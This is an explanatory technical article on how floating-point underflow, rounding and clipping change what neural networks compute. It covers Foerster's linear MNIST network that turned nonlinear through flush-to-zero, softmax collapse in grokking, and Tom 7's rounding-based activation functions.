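# Neural networks that depend on floating-point error: underflow, rounding and softmax collapse

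## How computer arithmetic differs from real arithmetic, and the terms of network training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make the function do a useful job, such as identifying the digit in an image. Textbooks define the function with real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers. Each floating-point number has a fixed number of bits, so most operations return a slightly inaccurate result. Engineers usually treat this error as noise and try to keep it small.

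In a few documented cases, a trained network's outputs depend on the difference between computer arithmetic and real arithmetic. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017). Jakob Foerster describes a network with no nonlinear parts that still computed a nonlinear function, because very small numbers became zero. He found its parameters with evolution strategies, a training method that skips the usual gradient calculation. Numerical error can also affect training, even when the finished network's outputs don't depend on it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces one learning failure to rounding in a single sum inside the function that scores the network's mistakes.

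### Number formats

A binary floating-point number has a sign, an exponent $e$ and a significand, which holds the digits. Zhang and Aiken (2025), in *Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks*, write its value as

$$(-1)^s \times (m_0.m_1m_2\ldots m_{p-1})_2 \times 2^e,$$

where $s$ is 0 or 1 and each $m$ is a binary digit. The number of digits, $p$, is the precision. This is scientific notation in base 2: the number 6.5 is $1.101_2 \times 2^2$. Because the exponent sets the scale, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with the numbers themselves. In float32, the 32-bit format, the gap is $2^{-23}$ just above 1, and it has grown to a whole unit by $2^{23}$, a little over eight million.

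A number is normal if its leading digit $m_0$ is 1. There is no need to store a digit that is always 1, which is how a sign, 8 exponent bits and a 24-digit significand fit into 32 bits. Scott and Tůma (2024), in *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic*, give these limits for the four formats that matter here:

| Format | Exponent bits | Precision $p$ | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
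|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | $1.18 \times 10^{-38}$ | $3.39 \times 10^{38}$ |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | $6.10 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.55 \times 10^{4}$ |
| float32 | 8 | 24 | $1.18 \times 10^{-38}$ | $3.40 \times 10^{38}$ |
| float64 | 11 | 53 | $2.22 \times 10^{-308}$ | $1.80 \times 10^{308}$ |

Google introduced bfloat16 for its machine-learning chips. It is the upper half of a float32 number, so it covers almost the same range with a third of the binary digits of precision. The other 16-bit format, float16, has three more binary digits of precision, but its largest finite value is 65,504.

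### Where the errors come from

The exact result of an operation usually falls between two representable numbers, so the machine must round it to one of them. The default rule in IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all hardware follows, is to choose the nearer number or, in a tie, the one whose last bit is 0. Under this rule, the relative error of a single operation is at most $2^{-p}$ within the normal range. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so 1.01 rounds to 1.0078125.

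Rounding has a harsher consequence when a large number meets a small one. In float32,

$$1 + 2^{-24} = 1.$$

The exact sum $1 + 2^{-24}$ lies halfway between 1 and its upper neighbour $1 + 2^{-23}$, and the tie rounds to 1. This loss of the small number is called absorption. A program that starts at 1 and adds $2^{-24}$ 16,777,216 times, one at a time, ends at 1, although the exact answer is 2. Prieto and colleagues put the limit for absorption into 1 at $2^{-23}$, twice as high, and so do Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Grokking or Glitching?*. Their figure would be right for a machine that cut off surplus digits. Under rounding to nearest, $1 + 1.5 \times 2^{-24}$ rounds up to $1 + 2^{-23}$, so the addition still changes the result. The factor of two is harmless in practice, but it explains why papers on this subject quote slightly different thresholds for the same effect.

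Near zero the trouble is the exponent, which cannot go below a minimum. The smallest normal float32 number is $2^{-126}$, and the next one up is only $2^{-149}$ away. If normal numbers were all there was, the gap between zero and $2^{-126}$ would be about eight million times as wide as the gap on the other side. Subnormal numbers fill it. They keep the exponent at its minimum and allow leading zeros in the significand, so they have fewer significant digits the smaller they get, down to a last value of $2^{-149}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. A result that falls below the normal range underflows, and with subnormals the loss of precision is gradual. Some hardware handles subnormals slowly, though, and a hardware or compiler setting, flush to zero, replaces them with zero:

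$$2^{-126} \times 2^{-10} = 2^{-136} \ \text{(with subnormals)}, \qquad 2^{-126} \times 2^{-10} = 0 \ \text{(with flush to zero)}.$$

Both behaviours can occur inside one program. OpenAI reported in 2017 that cuBLAS, the library that multiplied matrices on NVIDIA's chips, kept subnormals, while the machine-learning framework TensorFlow compiled its own operations with flush to zero. Published descriptions of a format can also disagree. According to Scott and Tůma, Intel's specification of bfloat16 does not support subnormals, but *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, lists Intel among the vendors that treat them in the standard way. Anyone who needs to know what happens to a tiny number has to check the particular machine and operation.

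At the other end of the range a result can overflow. In float16,

$$300 \times 300 = \infty,$$

since 90,000 is beyond the largest number. Exponentials get there quickly: $e^{89}$ is already too large for float32.

All this makes the order of operations matter. In float32,

$$(1 + 2^{-24}) + 2^{-24} = 1, \qquad 1 + (2^{-24} + 2^{-24}) = 1 + 2^{-23}.$$

Flush to zero can produce much larger relative discrepancies, but only among numbers close to zero. OpenAI gives the example of adding $2.5$, $-1.6$ and $1$, in units of the smallest normal number. The exact sum is $1.9$. Adding the first two terms first gives $0.9$, which becomes zero, so the final answer is $1$. Adding the last two first gives $-0.6$, which also becomes zero, so the final answer is $2.5$. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, cites dependence on the order of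 operations as the reason mathematically identical computations may differ in their last bits.

Some networks run on integers, for speed and to save memory. The format int8 holds the whole numbers from $-128$ to 127, and software that uses it for networks normally clips whatever falls outside:

$$100 + 100 = 127.$$

(Ordinary integer arithmetic would wrap around to $-56$.) The graph of the clipped result against the exact result is a straight line with a flat stretch at each end.

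### The exact function and the executed function

One set of parameters therefore corresponds to both an exact function and an executed function. The exact function is what the network would compute if its formulas were evaluated with real numbers. The executed function is what it computes on a given machine, with that machine's number format and operations. A network has one exact function but may have many executed functions, because changing the number format, the order of addition or the treatment of subnormals may change the result.

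A network with one input and two layers shows the difference between real and computer arithmetic. The first layer adds 1 to the input $x$ and the second subtracts 1, so the exact function is $(x + 1) - 1 = x$, a straight line. In float32, the executed function is a step function. Every input from 0 to $2^{-24}$ gives 0, and inputs just above that give $2^{-23}$. The rounding is negligible for an input of 5, but an input of $10^{-8}$ gives 0.

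Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, define a network as the function the computer executes. This function maps floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers, and its definition has to include the order in which each layer adds up its terms.

The distinction matters most for networks that consist only of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ of weights and adds a vector $b$ of biases. Two of them in a row give

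$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)\,x + (W_2b_1 + b_2),$$

which is again one matrix and one bias vector. The same step works for a hundred layers, so in exact arithmetic depth adds nothing. What a single layer of this kind cannot do is easy to see from "exclusive or", the function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Every function $f$ of the form above satisfies

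$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0),$$

and exclusive or would need $0 + 0 = 1 + 1$.

Designers get around this by placing an activation function, a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, between the layers. The most common is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Exclusive or can then be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$. A stack of layers with no activation function is called a linear network. Its collapse into one matrix holds only in exact arithmetic, because the derivation above regroups sums and products, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic.

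### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Most of the networks in question are classifiers. For each class $k$ the last layer outputs a raw score $z_k$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability went to the correct class $t$:

$$L = -\log q_t = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_t.$$

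Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41.

Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. This derivative is $q_k$ for every wrong class and $q_t - 1$ for the correct one, so in the example the three derivatives are $-0.335$, $0.245$ and $0.090$. They always sum to zero. In exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero, however close $q_t$ gets to 1, because the wrong classes always keep some probability.

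Logits above about 88 would make the exponentials overflow in float32. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that standard implementations therefore first subtract the largest logit from every logit. This leaves the exact probabilities unchanged, since the common factor cancels. The largest logit's term in the denominator becomes $e^0 = 1$, and the computer adds the exponentials of all the other classes to it. When those exponentials are small enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1, which Prieto and colleagues named softmax collapse.

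### Gradient descent, Adam and weight decay

The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. Gradient descent moves all the parameters $\theta$ a small step against it,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step may use the whole training set (a full batch) or a random part of it.

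Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers, using the textbook derivative of each operation. In the two-layer example above, "add 1" and "subtract 1" each have derivative 1, so backpropagation returns $1 \times 1 = 1$, the slope of the exact function. The function the computer executes is a staircase, with slope zero on every step and a jump between steps, and the computed gradient reflects neither. The gradients used in gradient descent therefore contain no information about nonlinearity that comes from rounding or underflow. They can also be wrong, because backpropagation itself runs in floating point.

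Few people use plain gradient descent for the experiments that follow. The usual choice is Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each parameter separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two moving averages per parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is

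$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

with suggested settings of $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$.

The division removes the scale of the gradient, so steady gradients of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$ both move the parameter by roughly $\eta$ per step. The step shrinks only when gradients shrink towards $\varepsilon$. A steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ produces half a normal step, and one of $10^{-10}$ about a hundredth. Adam can therefore still move the network with gradients so small that they would have almost no effect with most optimizers.

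The two averages also cover different time spans, roughly ten steps for $m$ and a thousand for $v$, so Adam takes unusually large steps when a gradient returns after a long run of zeros. Suppose that a parameter late in training has had a zero gradient for a long time and then receives a sizeable, constant one. The first update is about 3.2 times $\eta$, because $m$ is a tenth of the new gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ is only about a thirtieth of its size. If the gradient persists, the updates grow to about 6.6 times $\eta$ after a dozen steps, then shrink back towards $\eta$.

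Weight decay is a separate pull on the parameters, towards zero. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, start from, every step first shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction $\lambda$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

For plain gradient descent this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. For Adam it is not, because Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ along with everything else, and weights with large gradients would hardly shrink. Loshchilov and Hutter apply the decay outside that division, and their version is AdamW. In the common implementation the update becomes

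$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\theta\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 700 steps. Setting $\lambda = 0$ turns weight decay off.

### Evolution strategies

There is a way to train a network without differentiating its formulas. Evolution strategies run many copies of the network, each with slightly different random changes to the parameters, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity

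$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\delta)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\big],$$

where $F$ is the score, $\delta$ is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers, $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all $\delta$. In practice they draw $n$ perturbations, record the scores $F_1, \ldots, F_n$ and update

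$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i\,\delta_i.$$

The left side of the identity is the gradient of a blurred version of $F$, which is smooth even where $F$ is not. For example, a score that is 0 for negative $\theta$ and 1 for positive $\theta$ has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the derivative is undefined, so gradient descent cannot change $\theta$. Averaged over perturbations, the score rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with a slope of about $0.4/\sigma$ at $\theta = 0$.

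Each $F_i$ comes from running the network, so it reflects the executed function, including its staircases. Evolution strategies can therefore detect when underflow in some layer improves the score, which backpropagation cannot do. However, they need more computation because they estimate slopes by trial in random directions. In theory for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues argue that the number of steps depends instead on the difficulty of the problem, and that a larger network need not be harder to train this way.

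### Grokking

Much of the evidence about rounding and training comes from one odd phenomenon in small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) on tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number. In addition modulo 113, for instance, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The experimenters train the network on some of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs and test it on the rest. Each number is a separate symbol with no numerical meaning to the network, and the network can memorize the training pairs without learning anything that helps with the others.

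In the most striking run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached close to perfect accuracy on the training pairs in under a thousand steps. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking.

Weight decay helped more than anything else they tried. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, it more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Grokking can still happen without it, since the million-step run used Adam with no weight decay. With less training data, networks trained without weight decay often fail to grok, which Prieto and colleagues attribute to softmax collapse.

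## Linear networks that compute nonlinear functions through underflow

In exact arithmetic, extra layers add nothing to what a linear network can compute. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, trained linear networks of fifteen depths, from 3 layers to 100, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They noted that the accuracy was far below what nonlinear networks achieve. (The "nonlinear dynamics" in their title are those of training. The weights follow complicated paths, but the finished network still computes a linear function of its input.)

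In September 2017 Jakob Foerster reported on OpenAI's website that a three-layer linear network had classified MNIST digits much better than a linear function seems able to. The network's internal values were so close to zero that many underflowed, and Foerster had trained the network to use the underflow.

### The network and its scaling

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Foerster's network turns the 784 brightness values into 512 numbers, those into another 512, and those into ten logits, one for each digit. It has 669,706 parameters and no activation function. Its unusual feature is a pair of scaling steps. The network divides the first layer's output by $S = 2^{125}$, about $4 \times 10^{37}$, and multiplies by $S$ again at the very end:

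$$h_1 = \frac{W_1x + b_1}{S}, \qquad h_2 = W_2h_1 + \frac{b_2}{S}, \qquad z = S\left(W_3h_2 + \frac{b_3}{S}\right).$$

In exact arithmetic $S$ cancels, and the logits are $z = W_3(W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2)+b_3$, a linear function of the image plus a constant. Floating-point arithmetic normally gives the same answer with or without the scaling, because dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent and so adds no rounding error.

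The exception is a result below the normal range. Float32's smallest normal number is $2^{-126}$, so dividing by $2^{125}$ makes every nonzero first-layer value between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ subnormal. TensorFlow's own operations, here the division and the addition of biases, flushed such results to zero, while cuBLAS's matrix multiplications kept them.

Flushing saves time because arithmetic on subnormals can take hundreds of clock cycles, according to Intel's *Developer Guide and Reference*. All but the oldest of NVIDIA's chips keep subnormals by default, according to a passage from NVIDIA's programming guide in the forum thread *Default flush to zero mode on Fermi?*. Compiling a program with the switch `-ftz=true`, listed in NVIDIA's *nvcc Compiler Switches*, turns flushing on, and TensorFlow's developers had used this switch.

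The experiment needed this mix of operations that flush and operations that don't. The second layer's weights are initialized randomly with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/512}$, or about 0.06. The first-layer values that survive the division mostly have magnitudes between 0.5 and 1.5 times $2^{-125}$. A typical product of a weight and a value is therefore around $0.05 \times 2^{-125}$, well within the subnormal range. If cuBLAS had flushed after every step of the sum, these products would have become zero before they could accumulate, and the second layer would have output almost all zeros at its starting weights. Because cuBLAS kept the products, they could add up to totals in the normal range. TensorFlow then added the biases and flushed only the totals that were still subnormal.

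### Flushing as a function

With $m = 2^{-126}$, the effect of flushing on a single number is

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |x| < m,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The graph is the line $y = x$ except in a dead zone around zero, where it lies on the horizontal axis. The function jumps by $m$ at each edge of the dead zone. Signal-processing engineers call this function hard thresholding and use it at much larger scales to remove noise.

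The scaling makes this tiny dead zone large enough to matter. If one multiplies all the inner values of Foerster's network by $2^{125}$, to put them back on their original scale, the dead zone runs from $-1/2$ to $1/2$. Let $D$ be the function that replaces numbers in that range with zero. The executed function is then, apart from ordinary rounding,

$$\tilde h_1 = D(W_1x + b_1), \qquad \tilde h_2 = D\big(W_2\tilde h_1 + D(b_2)\big), \qquad z = D\big(W_3\tilde h_2 + D(b_3)\big).$$

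This is a conventional network with $D$ as its activation function. A scaling factor of $2^k$ puts the edge of the dead zone at $2^{k-126}$. With a factor of $2^{100}$, the edge would be at about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and the network would be effectively linear.

The chosen factor suits the starting weights well. With the usual pixel values of 0 to 1, the first layer's values begin with a standard deviation of about 0.47. Before any training, roughly 70% of them fall into the dead zone, as do about 60% of the second layer's values. The code divides the biases of the second and third layers by $S$ before adding them, so each bias, which starts at zero, has no effect until its magnitude reaches 1/2.

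A function is linear only if applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. $D$ is not linear, since $D(0.3) + D(0.3) = 0$ while $D(0.6) = 0.6$. The order-of-addition example from OpenAI's post, in which $2.5m$, $-1.6m$ and $m$ add up to either $m$ or $2.5m$, shows the same for $d$. All three inputs are normal numbers, so the example works on any machine that flushes its results. The post's other example is less sound because two of its inputs, $a = 0.4m$ and $b = 0.5m$, are subnormal. With $c = 1/m$, the post has $(a+b)c$ come out as 0 but $ac + bc$ as 0.9. A machine that also treats subnormal inputs as zero gets 0 for both.

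Whether inputs count as zero varies. IN2P3, the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, describes two separate settings on Intel's processors, one for results and one for inputs. For NVIDIA's chips, the forum thread *atomicAdd(float) does not add very small values* quotes a manual entry according to which one of the addition instructions flushes both. The network itself doesn't depend on the faulty example. If the bias additions in its second and third layers flushed their inputs too, the formula for the executed function would have another $D$ around $W_2\tilde h_1$ and another around $W_3\tilde h_2$, and the function would still be nonlinear. (The first layer adds its bias before the division, at ordinary scale, where flushing makes no practical difference.)

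### Exclusive or from two flushed values

A much smaller network, constructed here as an illustration, shows how a dead zone can do useful work. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

$$u_1 = 0.5\,(a+b), \qquad u_2 = a+b.$$

The network multiplies both by $2^{-126}$, and the machine flushes the results:

$$h_1 = d(2^{-126}u_1), \qquad h_2 = d(2^{-126}u_2).$$

The output is

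$$y = 2^{126}h_2 - 2^{127}h_1.$$

In exact arithmetic the two terms are both equal to $a+b$, so the output is always 0. The flushed network behaves differently:

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output, exact | Output, flushed | Output, subnormals on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $m$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $m$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $m$ | $2m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

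(The columns for $h_1$ and $h_2$ give the flushed values.)

If exactly one input is 1, then $2^{-126}u_1$ is $2^{-127}$, which is below the normal range and becomes zero. $2^{-126}u_2$ is exactly $m$, the smallest number that does not become zero. The output therefore has no second term to cancel the first, and it equals 1. If both inputs are 1, both hidden values stay nonzero, so the terms cancel and the output is 0. The network thus computes exclusive or, which no linear function can compute.

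With subnormals enabled, the machine stores $2^{-127}$ exactly, the terms cancel for every input, and the output is 0 again. All three output columns use the same parameters, and a reader who multiplied out the weights would conclude that the network always outputs 0.

The trick is more general than exclusive or. For any number $u$,

$$d(um) - 2\,d(um/2) = \begin{cases} um & \text{if } 1 \le |u| < 2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

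Both terms are flushed to zero when the input is below 1, and they cancel when it is 2 or more. Two flushed values can therefore pick out inputs in a band, which linear layers cannot do in exact arithmetic. A bias in the first layer shifts the band, a different weight stretches it, and a layer of 512 values can hold many such bands. The features in Foerster's trained network may not look like this, as the post doesn't describe them.

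### Why the training method matters

Someone who knows about the dead zone can choose weights by hand to compute exclusive or, but the weights for MNIST have to be learned. Foerster argued that backpropagation was the wrong method for learning them.

Backpropagation differentiates the written formula, which does not contain $d$. It uses $2^{-125}$ as the derivative of the division by $2^{125}$, even when the result becomes zero. The correct derivative of $d$ is 0 inside the dead zone and 1 outside it, and it does not exist at the jumps. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) follows the same convention as backpropagation, defining the derivative that a program uses for an activation function as a rounded version of the real derivative.

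One extra parameter in the exclusive-or network shows what can go wrong. Let $c$ multiply both hidden values before the flush and divide the output afterwards:

$$h_1 = d(c\,u_1m), \qquad h_2 = d(c\,u_2m), \qquad y = \frac{h_2 - 2h_1}{c\,m}.$$

In exact arithmetic the output is 0 for every $c$. In floating-point arithmetic, the output depends on which values underflow to 0, and that depends on $c$. For $c$ between 1 and 2, the network computes exclusive or. For $c$ of 2 or more, nothing underflows and the output is always 0. If the training error is the squared difference from exclusive or, summed over the four possible inputs, it is 0 in the first range and 2 in the second.

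If training starts at $c = 2.2$, backpropagation finds a derivative of exactly zero, because the terms cancel both in the written formula and in the stored values. Gradient descent would therefore never change $c$, although a small decrease would remove the entire error.

Evolution strategies run the network at nearby values of $c$ instead. With a perturbation size of $\sigma = 0.3$, one copy might have $c = 2.5$ and another $c = 1.9$. The first has an error of 2 and the second an error of 0. Taking minus the error as the score, the update formula estimates the slope as

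$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.3}\big[(-2)(+1) + (0)(-1)\big] \approx -3.3,$$

and the update lowers $c$. Averaged over all perturbations, the slope is about $-2.1$. The method needs no information about floating-point formats, because the effect of underflow is already in the scores. Salimans and colleagues evaluate perturbations in such opposite pairs to reduce the noise in the estimate. They had also pointed out, some months before Foerster's post, that a method without backpropagation can train networks with non-differentiable parts and suits low-precision hardware.

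With a perturbation as small as $\sigma = 0.01$, practically every copy would stay above 2, so all the scores would be equal and the estimated slope would be zero here too. A network trained on MNIST is less likely to get stuck this way because it has over a thousand hidden values for each of tens of thousands of images, and some of them are always close to the edge of a dead zone. Perturbing every first-layer weight by a random amount of about 0.01 changes a typical first-layer value by about 0.09, enough to move many values into or out of a dead zone that ends at 1/2.

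The case against backpropagation is weaker once a network has many values in the dead zone. The gradient for a weight is an error signal times the value that the weight multiplies, and programs take that value from the forward pass, after flushing. In the exclusive-or network with $c$ between 1 and 2, the original setting $c = 1$ gives stored hidden values, in units of $m$, of $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Gradient descent on the two output weights alone could learn the correct weights, $-2$ and 1, from these values. Backpropagation would compute the wrong derivatives only for parameters further back, whose effect passes through the flush.

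Most first-layer values in Foerster's network start in the dead zone. Backpropagation on the scaled network would therefore use nonlinear features when adjusting the last layer, even if it ignored the dead zone when adjusting the first. Wrong derivatives of this kind can still be useful, and engineers who train networks with rounded values often rely on them deliberately. OpenAI's post calls training a network like Foerster's by backpropagation "difficult or impossible". That is right about the derivative of the flush, but backpropagation might still benefit from the dead zone.

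### The results on MNIST

The deep linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images when trained with backpropagation. It reached over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images when trained with evolution strategies, with activations small enough to underflow. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so test errors fell from about 800 to about 330.

The training accuracy is better evidence than the test accuracy that the network was nonlinear. Test accuracy can improve for many reasons, including a training method that generalizes better. But on a fixed set of training images, no training method can make a network that computes linear functions more accurate than the best linear function. The 94% from backpropagation isn't exactly this limit, because gradient descent minimizes a loss rather than the number of mistakes. Still, it would be surprising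 if evolution strategies, a noisier method with less information per step, had found a linear function that eliminated more than five sixths of the remaining training errors. It is much more plausible that the network computed a nonlinear function when it was run, and the printed code shows where the nonlinearity would come from.

Evolution strategies can exceed Foerster's 96.7% on MNIST. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) compared the two training methods on MNIST. According to Uber's summary of this work in *deep neuroevolution*, evolution strategies can reach 99% with enough computation. Foerster's lower result could therefore be due to a weaker activation function, a shorter training run or a less suitable architecture. Foerster's post doesn't include a comparison that would separate these explanations,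 such as the same 784-512-512-10 network with ReLU, trained in the same way.

The post doesn't report other controls either, and the most informative would have been easy to run. Foerster could have rerun the trained weights in float64, whose normal range extends down to $2^{-1022}$, so none of the network's values would come near underflow unless they were already negligible. He could also have stayed in float32 and kept subnormals in every operation. Subnormals are spaced $2^{-149}$ apart, which the final multiplication by $2^{125}$ turns into $2^{-24}$. This would replace the dead zone, which reaches out to 1/2, with rounding steps about eight million times smaller. If the network works because of flushing, its accuracy should drop in both tests to that of a linear classifier or lower. It could be much lower, because evolution strategies tuned the function as computed with flushing and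 never evaluated it in exact arithmetic.

Such a rerun is possible on an ordinary processor, because Intel's compiler documentation describes an option that stops the compiler from inserting code to turn flushing on. According to the same documentation, the opposite option doesn't guarantee that every subnormal in a program becomes zero. PyTorch's maintainers (2024) confirmed that Apple's graphics chips treat float32 subnormals as zero, and they described the resulting mismatch with the main processor as intended. Moving the same weights from one device to another could therefore change the network's answers without any change to the program.

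The comparison between training methods is also incomplete. Foerster calls the network in both runs the same, but doesn't say whether the backpropagation run included the scaling by $2^{125}$. If it did not, the 94% shows only how well a linear function can do on MNIST, not whether backpropagation can exploit underflow. If it did, the result is evidence that backpropagation fails to exploit underflow, which is somewhat puzzling because the last layer should have benefited from the flushed features. It would have helped to run evolution strategies without the scaling, which should stay near the best accuracy a linear function can reach, and backpropagation with the scaling explicitly included.

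The post includes the code that computes the logits but not the training code. It doesn't report the population size, perturbation size, number of steps, amount of computation, or how much accuracy varies between random seeds. Each percentage may come from a single run.

It follows from the arithmetic that TensorFlow's flushing made a network that was linear as written compute a nonlinear function, and anyone can check the exclusive-or example by hand. The claim that training exploited this on MNIST, however, rests on four percentages in a short post, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), whose senior authors include Foerster, cites the experiment as the inspiration for a language model without activation functions. That model uses integers and gets its nonlinearity from clipping, so it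 does not test the underflow result.

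## Rounding and clipping used in place of activation functions

Underflow affects only numbers close to zero, so Foerster had to divide his network's values by $2^{125}$. Rounding affects numbers of almost any size, and clipping affects large ones. A set of small classifiers from 2023 used rounding in place of activation functions, and a language model from 2025 used clipping.

### A bent line made of multiplications

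Tom Murphy VII, who publishes as Tom 7, built the classifiers. His paper *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023) appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, from a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper's tone is comic, but the experiments are real and the source code is public. The idea goes back to a lecture about 20 years earlier, in which a professor explained why a network without nonlinear parts collapses into a single linear layer. Murphy objected that floating-point arithmetic doesn't allow the regrouping of operations that this collapse requires. The professor agreed in theory but not for practical purposes.

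Murphy therefore set out to build activation functions using only addition of constants and multiplication by constants. He worked in float16, whose 11 binary digits make the rounding errors large enough to exploit. One of the simplest candidates is

$$f(x) = (x + 128) - 128.$$

Float16 numbers are 1/8 apart between 128 and 256, and 1/16 apart between 64 and 128. Adding 128 to an input and then subtracting 128 therefore rounds inputs between 0 and 1 to multiples of 1/8, and inputs between −1 and 0 to multiples of 1/16. The graph of this function is a staircase with finer steps for negative inputs. The function is nonlinear, but its slope is zero on every step, so gradient descent can't use the nonlinearity.

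His best candidate, grad1, multiplies the input 500 times by $1 - 1/2048$, the largest float16 number below 1, and then once by 1.3232421875, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In exact arithmetic, these steps would multiply the input by about 1.0365.

Rounding makes the executed function nonlinear. Between 1/2 and 1, float16 numbers are 1/2048 apart. Multiplying $x$ by $1 - 1/2048$ in this range should subtract $x/2048$, which is more than half a gap but less than a whole one. The machine rounds the result to the nearest float16 number, which is the next one below $x$, so it always subtracts 1/2048. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the gaps are half as wide, so it subtracts 1/4096 each time. Repeated multiplication therefore subtracts a constant at each step, and that constant halves each time the value falls past a power of two.

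An input of 1 ends at $1 - 500/2048 = 0.7559$ before the final rescaling, whereas the exact answer is 0.7833. An input of 0.9 also stays above 1/2 throughout and loses the same 0.244. But an input of 0.6 reaches 1/2 after about 205 multiplications and loses only half as much in each of the remaining 295, for a total loss of 0.172. After the rescaling, the curve between 1/2 and 1 is approximately

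$$\mathrm{grad1}(x) \approx \begin{cases} 0.66x + 0.17 & \text{if } 0.5 \le x \le 0.744,\\ 1.32x - 0.32 & \text{if } 0.744 \le x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The same pattern repeats at half the size between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on towards zero, with a mirror image for negative inputs. The zigzag touches the line $y = x$ at each power of two and lies below it in between, by at most about 0.08.

### A derivative that includes the rounding

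Ordinary backpropagation would differentiate the written formula and use a slope of 1.0365 everywhere, missing the bends in grad1. Using the exact slope of grad1 as executed would be no better, because the function is also a staircase at the finest scale. Murphy needed the slope at an intermediate scale. Float16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so he computed grad1 for all of them and estimated the slope at each point, using a low-pass filter to smooth away the tiny steps. Backpropagation looked up its derivatives in the resulting table, where the slopes alternate between two levels.

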